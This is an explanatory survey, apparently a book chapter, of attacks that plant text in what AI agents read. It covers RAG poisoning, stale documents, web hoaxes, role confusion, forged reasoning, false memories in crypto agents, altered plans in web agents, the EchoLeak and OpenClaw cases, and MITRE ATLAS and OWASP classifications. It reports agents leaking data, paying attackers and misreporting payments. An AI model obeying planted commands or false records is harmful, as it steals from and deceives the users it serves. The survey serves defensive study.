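An attacker who can't tamper with an assistant's memory of a user may still be able to add to the documents the assistant searches. Retrieving documents and having a model answer from them is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The documents might come from a company's internal files, Wikipedia or the open web. For a planted document to affect an answer, the software has to retrieve it, and the model then has to rely on it over the other documents and what it learned in training.

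Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to study such attacks on RAG systems systematically. They chose $M$ questions and a false target answer for each, and measured the attack's success rate like this:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\ \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big]$$

- $Q_i$ is a question and $R_i$ is the false answer that the attacker wants.
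- $\mathcal{D}$ is the original collection, $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts, and $\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma$ is the two together.
- $\mathcal{E}$ stands for retrieval, which returns the $k$ texts closest to the question.
- $\mathrm{LLM}$ is the model's answer, given the question and those $k$ texts.
- $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer matches $R_i$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula gives the share of questions on which the attack succeeds.

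In the formula, $\mathcal{E}$ determines whether a planted text reaches the model, and $\mathrm{LLM}$ determines whether the model then gives the false answer. A planted text contributes nothing if it fails at either step.

The main experiment used 100 questions and a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers planted five texts for each question, and the system retrieved five texts to answer it. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each gave the false answer 97% of the time. The attacker didn't need access to the collection's existing texts, the retrieval software or the model.

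Weaker attacks in the same paper show that both steps matter. When the planted text only repeated the question, the software always retrieved it, but PaLM 2 gave the false answer just 3% of the time because the text contained no answer to copy. When the researchers planted the falsehood with nothing to help retrieval, the software found only about half of the planted texts, and the attack's success rate fell to 69%.

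They also tried planting instructions to give the false answer, as in a prompt injection, and this succeeded 62% of the time. The rate was lower partly because the software retrieved fewer of these texts. On another set of questions, where it retrieved nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, plain false statements succeeded every time and instructions 93% of the time. An attacker who wants a false answer therefore does not need instructions, and a defence that looks only for instructions would miss the more effective attack.

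These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and the design made the second step too easy. The attacker planted five texts and the system retrieved five, so nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test doesn't show whether a model can weigh conflicting evidence. Zou and colleagues' own results support the objection, since the attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five texts and so included genuine passages.

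### When the sources disagree

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question. Its attack, CorruptRAG, presents the correct answer as out of date, which gives the model a reason to disregard every source that supports it.

Korn tested the CorruptRAG attack on two systems that both used GPT-5-mini. All 921 test questions had correct evidence among the ten passages that the software would normally retrieve, and at most one passage in ten was planted. Without planted text, both systems answered about 92% of the questions correctly. In a basic system, which gives the model all ten passages at once, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of the questions that the system answered correctly without it. In a system where the model writes code to search a much larger body of text on the topic, the attack succeeded on 24.4%.

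The system's design evidently makes a large difference, but the reason is less clear. The more robust system also gave the model far more genuine text to compare with the planted passage, so its advantage may owe as much to the extra evidence as to better reasoning. In three of the four designs Korn tried, most of CorruptRAG's extra success over a plainly written false passage came after retrieval, mainly because the planted text discredited the other passages.

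In another of Korn's designs, ten agents each read one passage and then debate, so that nine agents with genuine passages might outvote one that was misled. The system had trouble reaching any conclusion and failed to answer 41.4% of questions even when all the passages were genuine. Korn's version differs from the original design, which may partly explain these failures.

A model tested with questions about Wikipedia may already know the answers. To avoid this, Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, invented four small webs with 15,476 articles about organisations and events that don't exist. Agents could search and read without limit. In half of the runs, they put one false article at the top of the search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%.

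The agents hardly reacted to the contradictory evidence. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it, and the models still reported high confidence in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. That was a small sample from one of the four webs, but it shows the questions were answerable.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high position in the results as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they didn't test the false article lower in the results, and it may have been persuasive wherever it appeared. All six models came from OpenAI, and the newest was GPT-5, so the exact numbers aren't a reliable measure of current agents.

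### When a document contradicts what the model knows

The remaining comparison is between a document and the model's training. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied it without any attacker. They collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, such as medical guidelines that once recommended beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. They then gave models a document with the old advice. Their measure counts only the damage done by retrieval:

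$$P_m = \frac{1}{|E_m|}\sum_{i\in E_m}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i) \neq y_i^*\big]$$

Here $E_m$ is the set of questions that model $m$ answers correctly with no document, $\hat{y}_m(q_i, d_i)$ is its answer to question $q_i$ when given the outdated document $d_i$, and $y_i^*$ is the current answer. A question that the model gets wrong without a document can't raise $P_m$.

GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. It abandoned a much smaller share in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and the policies of online platforms (2 of 15), though these samples are small. The wording of the prompt strongly affects such figures. Small Qwen and Llama models abandoned 37% and 30% of their correct medical answers when the prompt only included the document, and 75% and 66% when it also told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior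 knowledge. It isn't clear whether GPT-5.5 received that instruction, so its medical result may partly reflect compliance with it.

Models need to know when to defer to a retrieved document. Teaching them to trust their training more wouldn't solve the problem, because developers add retrieval to make up for training that has gone out of date. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied current documents, the models followed them 97–100% of the time in the cases where they had been wrong. Dates alone helped the models little. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed the same document with question dates before and after the advice changed, and even the large models rarely changed their answers to match. Once the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen 72B gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases.

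That is encouraging for a hospital or law firm that keeps good records of which guidance is in force. Expiry dates help less against planted text, because an attacker can leave the date out or invent a later one.

These documents do not neatly fit the idea of a planted falsehood, because their writers were honest and the advice was correct at the time. An assistant that presents that advice as current still produces misinformation, although an accurate summary of what the guideline said in an earlier year would not be misinformation.

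### Claims planted on web pages

In February 2026 the journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that named him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. He wrote the page in 20 minutes and made up the contest and some of the contestants. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), Google's Gemini app, the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) noted that Anthropic's Claude did not present it as true.

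The hoax passed through both steps easily because hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists. A search on the subject would find Germain's page, and no other source contradicted it. The case shows how quickly a claim can spread from one obscure site to several assistants, but not that the same assistants would repeat a claim from a lone page against a large body of contrary evidence.

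A test of better-known falsehoods gave more reassuring results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots may have done well because journalists had already refuted many of these stories, so a search could also find the refutations.

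The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles refuting the claims.

Such errors cost people money most directly when they shop. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study by the company Podqi, in which researchers asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites, such as ones impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The assistants recommended the risky site in 57% of those answers, listed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in only 9%. Smaller brands fared worst, which fits the hot-dog case, since a small brand probably has fewer genuine pages to compete with the fake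 shop. The people who built these sites may have been targeting shoppers who use ordinary search engines, but an assistant that recommends their sites still helps them.

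## How planted text takes effect within one task

When the invoice assistant reads the thief's email, the model receives the bookkeeper's request and the email in one sequence of tokens. The harness inserts special tokens that mark one stretch as the user's message and another as a tool's result. These markers are tokens too, and the model follows instructions in the user's message rather than those in a tool's result only because it was trained to.

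Databases can separate commands from data more firmly than language models can. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a website form, and the database runs them. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a user's data as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model uses that line and the recruiter's instructions in the same prediction.

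This explains why the mistake is possible, but not why it happens as often as it does, given that models receive the markers. A model that follows a command on a web page may have lost track of where the command came from, or it may represent the source correctly and follow the command anyway. The two faults would need different fixes, and the model's output alone doesn't show which one occurred.

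### Measuring whose words the model takes them to be

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool result, the model's private reasoning and its answer to the user. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes for each token) and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the role from them. Because the passages were identical under every marker, the probe could learn only how the markers change the activations, and nothing about how users or web pages typically sound. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe gives a score such as

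$$\mathrm{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the model represents the token as the user's words.

The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. They marked the users' messages as tool results, which is how a command planted on a web page would arrive. The models still registered text that sounded like a user's as coming from the user. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to about zero if the models relied on the markers. The score for "tool result" never exceeded 20%.

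The researchers also tested whether the score predicts what an agent does. The agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which attributed the command to the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest. Even among the versions that named the user as the source, the agent sent the file more often when Userness was higher, so the attribution doesn't fully explain the pattern.

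This is good evidence that models misperceive sources, but Ye and colleagues go too far when they say that the boundary between roles "does not exist" inside the model. The tool markers raised the tool score somewhat, so they have some effect inside the model. The text around the command could also affect obedience for reasons unrelated to perceived roles. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may track sources better.

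### Marking every token

A more direct test is to change how the model receives sources and see whether it obeys planted commands less often. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, the word "pay" starts with the same embedding whether the bookkeeper or the thief wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave it two. If $e_x$ is the usual embedding of token $x$, the modified model uses

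$$\text{instruction: } e_x \qquad\qquad \text{data: } R\,e_x$$

where $R$ is a fixed rotation that takes each pair of numbers $(a, b)$ to $(-b, a)$. Every token of data then carries a sign of its role from the first layer onward, and outside text can't remove it, because the software assigns the roles.

The researchers trained the modified models on about 52,000 ordinary, attack-free tasks. They gave standard models the same training, along with markers and a prompt identifying which part was data. They scored each model by putting an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part and checking whether the model followed it only when it was in the instruction part. The rotation improved this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of indirect prompt injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1%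 on another.

These models weren't trained to resist attacks, so the clearer marking probably caused the improvement. This supports the view that models obey planted commands partly because they can't reliably separate them from real instructions. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, also built labels of origin into a model and report better resistance, including to attacks unlike those in training. But the benefit depends on how the marking is added. Zverev and colleagues found almost no improvement over the standard models with an older method, which shifts the embeddings of data by a learned amount.

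Their tests used small models, with at most 13 billion parameters, in single exchanges without tools. More than a quarter of the attacks in one test still worked. Separating commands from data also does nothing against a false claim such as the thief's.

### Commands, claims and false records

The thief could plant a command, a claim or a false record.

- A command tells the agent to do something, such as paying the invoice at once.
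- A claim says something about the world, for example that the supplier has changed banks. Poisoned document collections mostly work through claims.
- A false record misreports what the user asked or what the agent has already done. It might say that the bookkeeper approved the new account this morning, or that the assistant has checked it with the bank.

A planted command works only if the agent treats its writer as having an authority that the writer lacks. A false record makes it look as if someone with that authority has already made the decision. An assistant that would refuse a stranger's order to pay a new account might well make the same payment if it seemed to be the next step in a job the bookkeeper had approved.

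Someone who writes an email controls part of one observation in the agent's trajectory. A false record imitates or alters the user's prompt or a whole step (an action and its observation). The model has no memory outside the context to check the record against. It also has good reason to rely on the record, because an agent that reconsidered every earlier decision would never finish a task.

Ye and colleagues tested how strongly a model is influenced by text that looks like its own earlier reasoning. In their test, an agent read a web page containing a command to upload a private file. The command alone worked 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. When the page also contained text that imitated the model's reasoning and concluded that the upload was justified, the attack worked 56% to 70% of the time. The attacker didn't need access to the agent's real record,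 because the forged reasoning was part of the page.

The forgeries' success doesn't seem to have depended on how good their argument was. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. Rewording the forgeries so that they no longer sounded like the model, without changing the argument, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. On average, the probes scored the forgeries higher for "own reasoning" (79%) than the model's real reasoning (68%).

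Commands, claims and false records often overlap. "The user has approved this payment" is worded as a claim but works as a false record. A step that an attacker inserts into an agent's plan is worded as a command, but the agent reads it as its own earlier decision. A true record can also lend authority to a command. Patlan and colleagues tested an ElizaOS agent that trades cryptocurrency. When its owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences they tested stopped a stranger on X from getting the agent to send money, because the genuine transfer in its history made the stranger's request look normal.

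Considering what one would have to check is probably more useful than insisting on a single label. One would check whether the writer of a command is allowed to give it, whether a claim is true, and whether a recorded event took place. The last may be the easiest to establish if the software keeps a log that nothing in the context can alter.

### False histories in cryptocurrency agents

Patlan and colleagues wanted a broader term than prompt injection because they thought earlier work had neglected the agent's stored history. ElizaOS keeps one history for all its users and platforms. The researchers posted a Discord message containing an invented conversation in which an administrator told the agent to send every transfer to one account and the agent agreed. The agent answered only the harmless question at the end of the message but stored the whole message. When a user on X later asked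 for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's account on a test network.

That attack required only the ability to post a message. In another demonstration, the researchers edited the agent's database directly, which in practice would take an insider, a security flaw or a badly configured server.

To measure the effect, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench, whose main part has 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks involving transfers, trades and votes. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's result or in a block of retrieved memory, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Claude Sonnet. The text was more effective in memory for all four models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost never followed it in a tool's result but followed it 55.1% of the time in memory. Warnings in the system prompt greatly weakened the attacks through tools but weakened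 those through memory much less. Of three programs for detecting prompt injection, the best missed about half of the false memories. The researchers suspect that these programs detect orders, whereas a false memory resembles an instruction that the agent accepted long ago.

Differences in how the text was presented may explain part of the gap between the two rates. The researchers wrapped the text in the tool results in an emphatic appeal from an earlier benchmark, to give those attacks their best chance. If a model had learned to recognise that appeal, the near-zero rate would be weak evidence about less familiar attacks. The memory block also arrived alongside the user's request, with a line saying it had been retrieved for the current task. That placement could lend the text authority whether or not it read like history. Finally, the 55.1% success rate applies only once the text is in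 memory, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an attacker would get it there.

Training can reduce this weakness, at least for simple tasks. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 14B, on examples that included such attacks, and the attacks' success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%. The test had only 31 single-step tasks, all from the same field as the training examples.

### Altered plans in web agents

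Some agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, but they still keep a record of the current task. In *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues studied two agents that operate a web browser. In Agent-E, one model writes a plan and reviews it after each step, while another carries out the steps. Browser-use has no separate plan and chooses each step based on the record so far. The attacker could alter the stored plan or record, but not the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code.

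The researchers call this the weakest form of context manipulation and regard their results as a lower bound. That seems wrong, because editing a stored plan requires access to the user's device, a cloud service or something like a compromised browser extension, whereas anyone can put up a web page. In one of the two benchmarks, a language model also tailored the planted text to the agent's current task, so the attacker would need to read the context as well as write to it.

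In that benchmark, the attacker tried to make the agents send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site during 45 ordinary browsing tasks. Without defences, commands on web pages and altered context both succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then added safety guidelines to the system prompt and put markers around web content. Commands on web pages mostly stopped working, but altered context still succeeded in up to 46% of cases with Agent-E and 63% with Browser-use. Part of this gap is to be expected, because the markers did not cover the altered plan.

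The altered steps were also less effective when they had no connection with what the user wanted. Browser-use sent the data only 19% of the time in those cases. Agent-E had some protection because its planner compared new steps with the user's request and rejected obvious mismatches.

The other benchmark tested what Agent-E would say as well as what it would do. It had 15 examples of each kind of attack, and each example was run five times. When the altered plan fitted the subject of the question, Agent-E repeated a planted opinion 94.7% of the time but a planted factual error only 18.7% of the time. It promoted an advertiser's product 78.7% of the time. An agent told to name the wrong country as the world's most populous will find pages that contradict this, whereas the most influential gadget is a matter of opinion. A user who asks for a recommendation is therefore easier to mislead than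 one who asks for a fact. These percentages come from few examples, and GPT-4o did the planning in all of them.

### What newer models do

Those models are now old, and later tests have had mixed results. *INFUSE* (2026) tested indirect prompt injection on several model families and judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised on average. Newer or more capable models weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%.

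In tests of attacks through memory, realism can matter more than the choice of model. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), none of the 21 models leaked data in a first screen, which used an empty memory store and an early version of the memory software. In a later test with a filled store and corrected software, GPT-5.1 leaked data in all ten runs and o3 in nine. The four Gemini models from the first screen each leaked data in one to ten of their ten runs. *Bad Memory* (2026) planted text in the files where agents keep instructions and preferences. In tests that combined different attacks, the average success rate against GPT-5.2 was 22.5%, with only ten trials for each combination. These rates aren't comparable with Patlan and colleagues' 55.1%, because the tasks and attacks differ, but they show that false memories still work on much newer models.

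### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but anyone can email an employee.

In the team's tests described in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), an employee asked Copilot about an ordinary matter, and the software retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in the context and include it in a web address in the answer. The program displaying the answer automatically tried to load that address, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

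According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot had no tool for sending email. Its unauthorised action was to write an answer that leaked data when a program loaded whatever the answer pointed to. Limiting an agent's tools therefore doesn't necessarily prevent it from sending data out. The planted email could also keep Copilot from naming it as a source, so the employee would have seen no sign that an outsider had influenced the answer.

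Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history, the files and messages it had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. How much an attacker got would have depended on what the employee asked about. Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a restriction on where images could load from, but the researchers bypassed all three. Ravia calls the flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of a confused deputy, and exploiting it required only a planted command, not a false record.

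Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft made initial repairs by April. In May Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies published the details on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft now strips some links and images from incoming external content and lets Copilot exclude external messages in certain contexts. They worked only from public information and didn't reproduce the attack, so their account of the fix is second-hand. The changes they mention control what reaches the model and don't require it to get better at recognising who wrote what.

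Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The flaw was in a real product, but no theft is known to have resulted from it. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

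That analysis also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden instructions in an email made the tool collect data from the user's Gmail account and send it out from OpenAI's servers, where the user's company couldn't observe the traffic. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another flaw in Copilot that let an outsider obtain information through command injection. The brief description doesn't explain how the flaw worked, but its wording is almost identical to Microsoft's description of EchoLeak.

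## Attack techniques in the public catalogues

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak worked in much the same way, but their names don't show it. Public catalogues describe attacks in shared terms, so that a bank and a software company can tell whether they face the same problem. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP ranks the risks that its contributors consider most serious.

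A technique is something an attacker does, such as planting a false document in a company's files, while a risk is something that can go wrong with or without an attacker. Excessive agency and misinformation are both risks because they can cause damage without an attacker.

### How MITRE ATLAS works

MITRE's catalogue, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems (ATLAS), lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 release (MITRE ATLAS, 2026). Tactics are an attacker's aims at different stages, such as getting in, staying in and stealing data, and techniques are ways of achieving them. For example, poisoning an agent's memory is a technique that serves the tactic of persistence, which means keeping a foothold in the system.

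Each technique has an evidence level. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- **Feasible** means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated** means that it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or in a mock attack by a security team.
- **Realized** means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The levels record the strongest evidence for a technique, not how common it is or how often it succeeds. One real incident is enough for "Realized", and further incidents don't change the label.

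MITRE writes ATLAS with considerable help from industry. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for a project that helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month, so the wording and levels from July may already have changed. The first 14 entries on agents came from a collaboration with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents and had already published its own list of attacks on them.

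### Context poisoning in memories and threads

ATLAS defines AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) as manipulating the context of an agent's language model to influence its responses or actions. The technique could therefore lead to either a false answer or an unauthorised payment. Its stated purpose is to change the agent's behaviour persistently, so it is narrower than context manipulation as Patlan and colleagues use the term. A command on a web page that works once and does not persist would be classed as prompt injection instead.

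The entry has two forms. In the Memory form, the attacker plants content in the agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. Users normally change an assistant's memory by talking to it, and text that an attacker plants in the conversation can change the memory in the same way. The new memory might be an instruction, such as to leak private conversations, or content meant to manipulate the user in service of a hidden agenda.

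In the Thread form, the attacker puts malicious instructions into a conversation, which remain in effect until the conversation ends. That can take a long time, since some threads continue over several sessions and larger context windows keep old messages in view for longer. Several people may also share a thread, as in MITRE ATLAS's example of an agent in a Slack channel, where one participant's message can affect how the agent later deals with everyone else. The description of the Thread form covers only instructions, so a false claim posted in the same channel would fit the general definition of context poisoning better.

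MITRE rates the general entry and both forms "Demonstrated". For the Memory form, that is reasonable until someone documents a case with a victim. Microsoft found 31 companies trying to plant preferences in assistants' memories, and Automation Switch files those attempts under the Memory entry, which may suggest a higher rating. But Microsoft didn't establish that any of the attempts changed a recommendation, and it is debatable whether a company that does this through a "Summarize with AI" button is an attacker.

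### Poisoned data behind an agent's tools

In the ATLAS technique AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), an attacker tampers with a source of information that an agent reaches through a tool, such as a document store, a database, a search index or an outside data service. The attacker can plant false or misleading information, or malicious instructions meant to cause an indirect prompt injection, and may write either kind of content so that it turns up in common searches.

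An earlier version of the entry, preserved in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, also covered both kinds of content, but it described the place only as somewhere on the victim's system. On 31 July 2026, MITRE rewrote the entry to distinguish it from its neighbours, mostly by who controls the source:

- If the agent reads a page on the attacker's own website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise instead.
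- If the attacker gets the text in through something open to the public, such as a company's email or support desk, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application may apply as well.
- If the tool itself is malicious and alters its own results, the technique is AI Agent Tool Poisoning. A mail tool that faithfully returns a thief's email isn't poisoned, but the data it returns is.

The entry covers both false information and instructions, and either can cause false answers or unauthorised actions, so a security team that finds a case of it can't infer what harm to look for. The thief's email contains only false information but causes both harms, while the instructions that Zou and colleagues planted made models give false answers.

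MITRE rates tool data poisoning only "Feasible", its lowest level, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the catalogue. RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), planting content in data that a retrieval system indexes, has a heavily overlapping definition but is rated "Demonstrated". EchoLeak also looks like a demonstration of tool data poisoning, if Copilot's search of an employee's mailbox counts as a tool. MITRE may have filed the relevant cases under other entries.

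### Triggered injection and tool invocation

In triggered prompt injection (AML.T0051.002), a planted instruction has no effect until a user's action or an event in the victim's environment leads an agent to read it. For example, an incoming email might start an agent automatically, or someone might ask about a document that has been in a shared folder for weeks. The attacker aims to gain a foothold in the system or to target an unsuspecting user. MITRE rates this technique "Demonstrated".

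A related entry, Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094), covers planted instructions that tell the agent to wait. Some agents can't use certain tools during a turn in which they have read untrusted text, but that restriction may no longer apply if the agent carries out the instructions in a later turn. A control that checks only the current turn can therefore fail even when it works as designed. This entry is also marked "Demonstrated".

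In AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), often the next step, an attacker with some access to an agent uses its tools to retrieve sensitive information, run code or reach services that the attacker couldn't otherwise use. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. In July 2026, MITRE extended the entry to cover agents that open other applications indirectly, for instance through a special link, which may bypass the usual user confirmation.

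MITRE rates tool invocation "Demonstrated", but it rates Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) "Realized". The second technique is a special case of the first, so any evidence for it is also evidence for the first. MITRE evidently rates each entry separately. A rating is therefore best read as a minimum, because a related entry may show that the attack has occurred outside a laboratory.

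### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to analyse four attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision.

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. The researcher read passwords and keys for connected services from the configuration, then used the chat window to gain full control of the container (the isolated environment in which the agent ran).
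- On 26 January, researchers published a skill containing a hidden prompt that could run code on a user's machine. They also exploited flaws in the skill registry's software to make it look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- On 1 February, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host machine.
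- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could imitate the special tokens that OpenClaw uses to control its model. The agent ran a script, which planted lasting instructions in its future system prompts. The attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

These cases differ in how much they depended on planted text. The malicious link mainly exploited ordinary flaws in the software around the model, so even a model that ignored every command from strangers wouldn't have stopped it. The HiddenLayer attack depended on the model mistaking a web page's text for control tokens. It began as a one-off injection and became persistent because later sessions loaded the attacker's instructions as part of the system prompt.

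MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of third-party skills in memory in the same form, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A false memory about a supplier's bank account would have looked just like something the user had said. The same agent read untrusted text and carried out powerful actions, and it needed no approval for destructive operations, even when old, untrusted memories had influenced them.

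The investigation's broader conclusions need more caution. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) maps the four attacks to find "chokepoint techniques" on which attackers rely. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. But security researchers carried out all four attacks and reported them within ten days of one another. The pattern shows what skilled people tried first on a popular new agent, and criminals may choose differently.

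MITRE also uses a technique's evidence level to indicate how likely it is in the real world. This is a rough guide at best, because a rare technique keeps the label "Realized" after one incident. The levels also change. Data destruction through an agent's tools moved from "Demonstrated" in February to "Realized" by July.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's lists come from its GenAI Security Project, an open community with more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Hundreds of security experts contributed to the 2026 list for applications built on language models, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Security companies sponsor the project and employ some of its leaders. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at the security firm Exabeam.

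OWASP published a separate list for agentic applications in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Its Agent Goal Hijack entry covers attacks that redirect an agent from its user's goal to the attacker's. A planted email that made the invoice assistant stop paying bills and send out the customer list would be a clear example. The thief's email isn't one, because the assistant still pursues the bookkeeper's goal of paying the supplier but sends the money to the wrong place.

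Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) is closer to ATLAS's context poisoning. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a co-lead of the entry describes its central concern as an agent that processes untrusted input and then "carries it forward". The co-lead's example is MemoryTrap, a flaw Cisco researchers found in Claude Code that could turn a developer's routine task into a lasting prompt injection.

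OWASP's list for language models, published on 3 August 2026, treats the model as one component of an application. OWASP intends readers to move to the agentic list once the model can call tools and remember things between sessions, but the lists overlap. Excessive agency is mostly a problem of models with tools, yet it ranks third on the language-model list. According to Invicti, OWASP has also extended that list's prompt injection entry to cover persistence in memory, so a poisoned memory can now come under either list.

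### The invoice theft in each catalogue

The table matches each stage of the invoice example with the closest catalogue entries. It also includes two variations, one in which the thief adds a command to the email and one in which the assistant saves the new account number.

| What happens | Closest ATLAS technique and its level | Closest OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's mail tool returns the false notice | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (Feasible) | Prompt injection, on a broad definition |
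| The email also orders the assistant to skip its checks | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (Demonstrated) | Prompt injection |
| The assistant pays the thief | AI Agent Tool Invocation (Demonstrated), loosely | Excessive agency, if nothing verifies the payee |
| The assistant reports that it has paid the supplier | No close match among the entries above | Misinformation |
| The assistant saves the thief's account number | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (Demonstrated) | Memory and Context Poisoning |

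The first row depends on how prompt injection is defined. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. The thief's notice arguably fits that definition, but not the narrower one, which requires a planted command. Two companies could therefore report the same kind of theft under different headings.

The payment only loosely matches tool invocation because the thief never had access to the agent in the ordinary sense. The bookkeeper started the task, and the assistant chose to call the payment tool. The thief only had to supply one argument, the account number.

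ATLAS has entries about misleading a user, including writing content for retrieval that will influence the user (AML.T0066) and making an answer look trustworthy, for example with false citations (AML.T0067). But the assistant's false report was a by-product of the false notice. The thief didn't design the report and may not have thought about it, so it fits poorly in a catalogue of what attackers do on purpose. OWASP's misinformation risk covers it easily because that risk doesn't require an attacker to have intended the falsehood.

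### What OWASP's ranking measures

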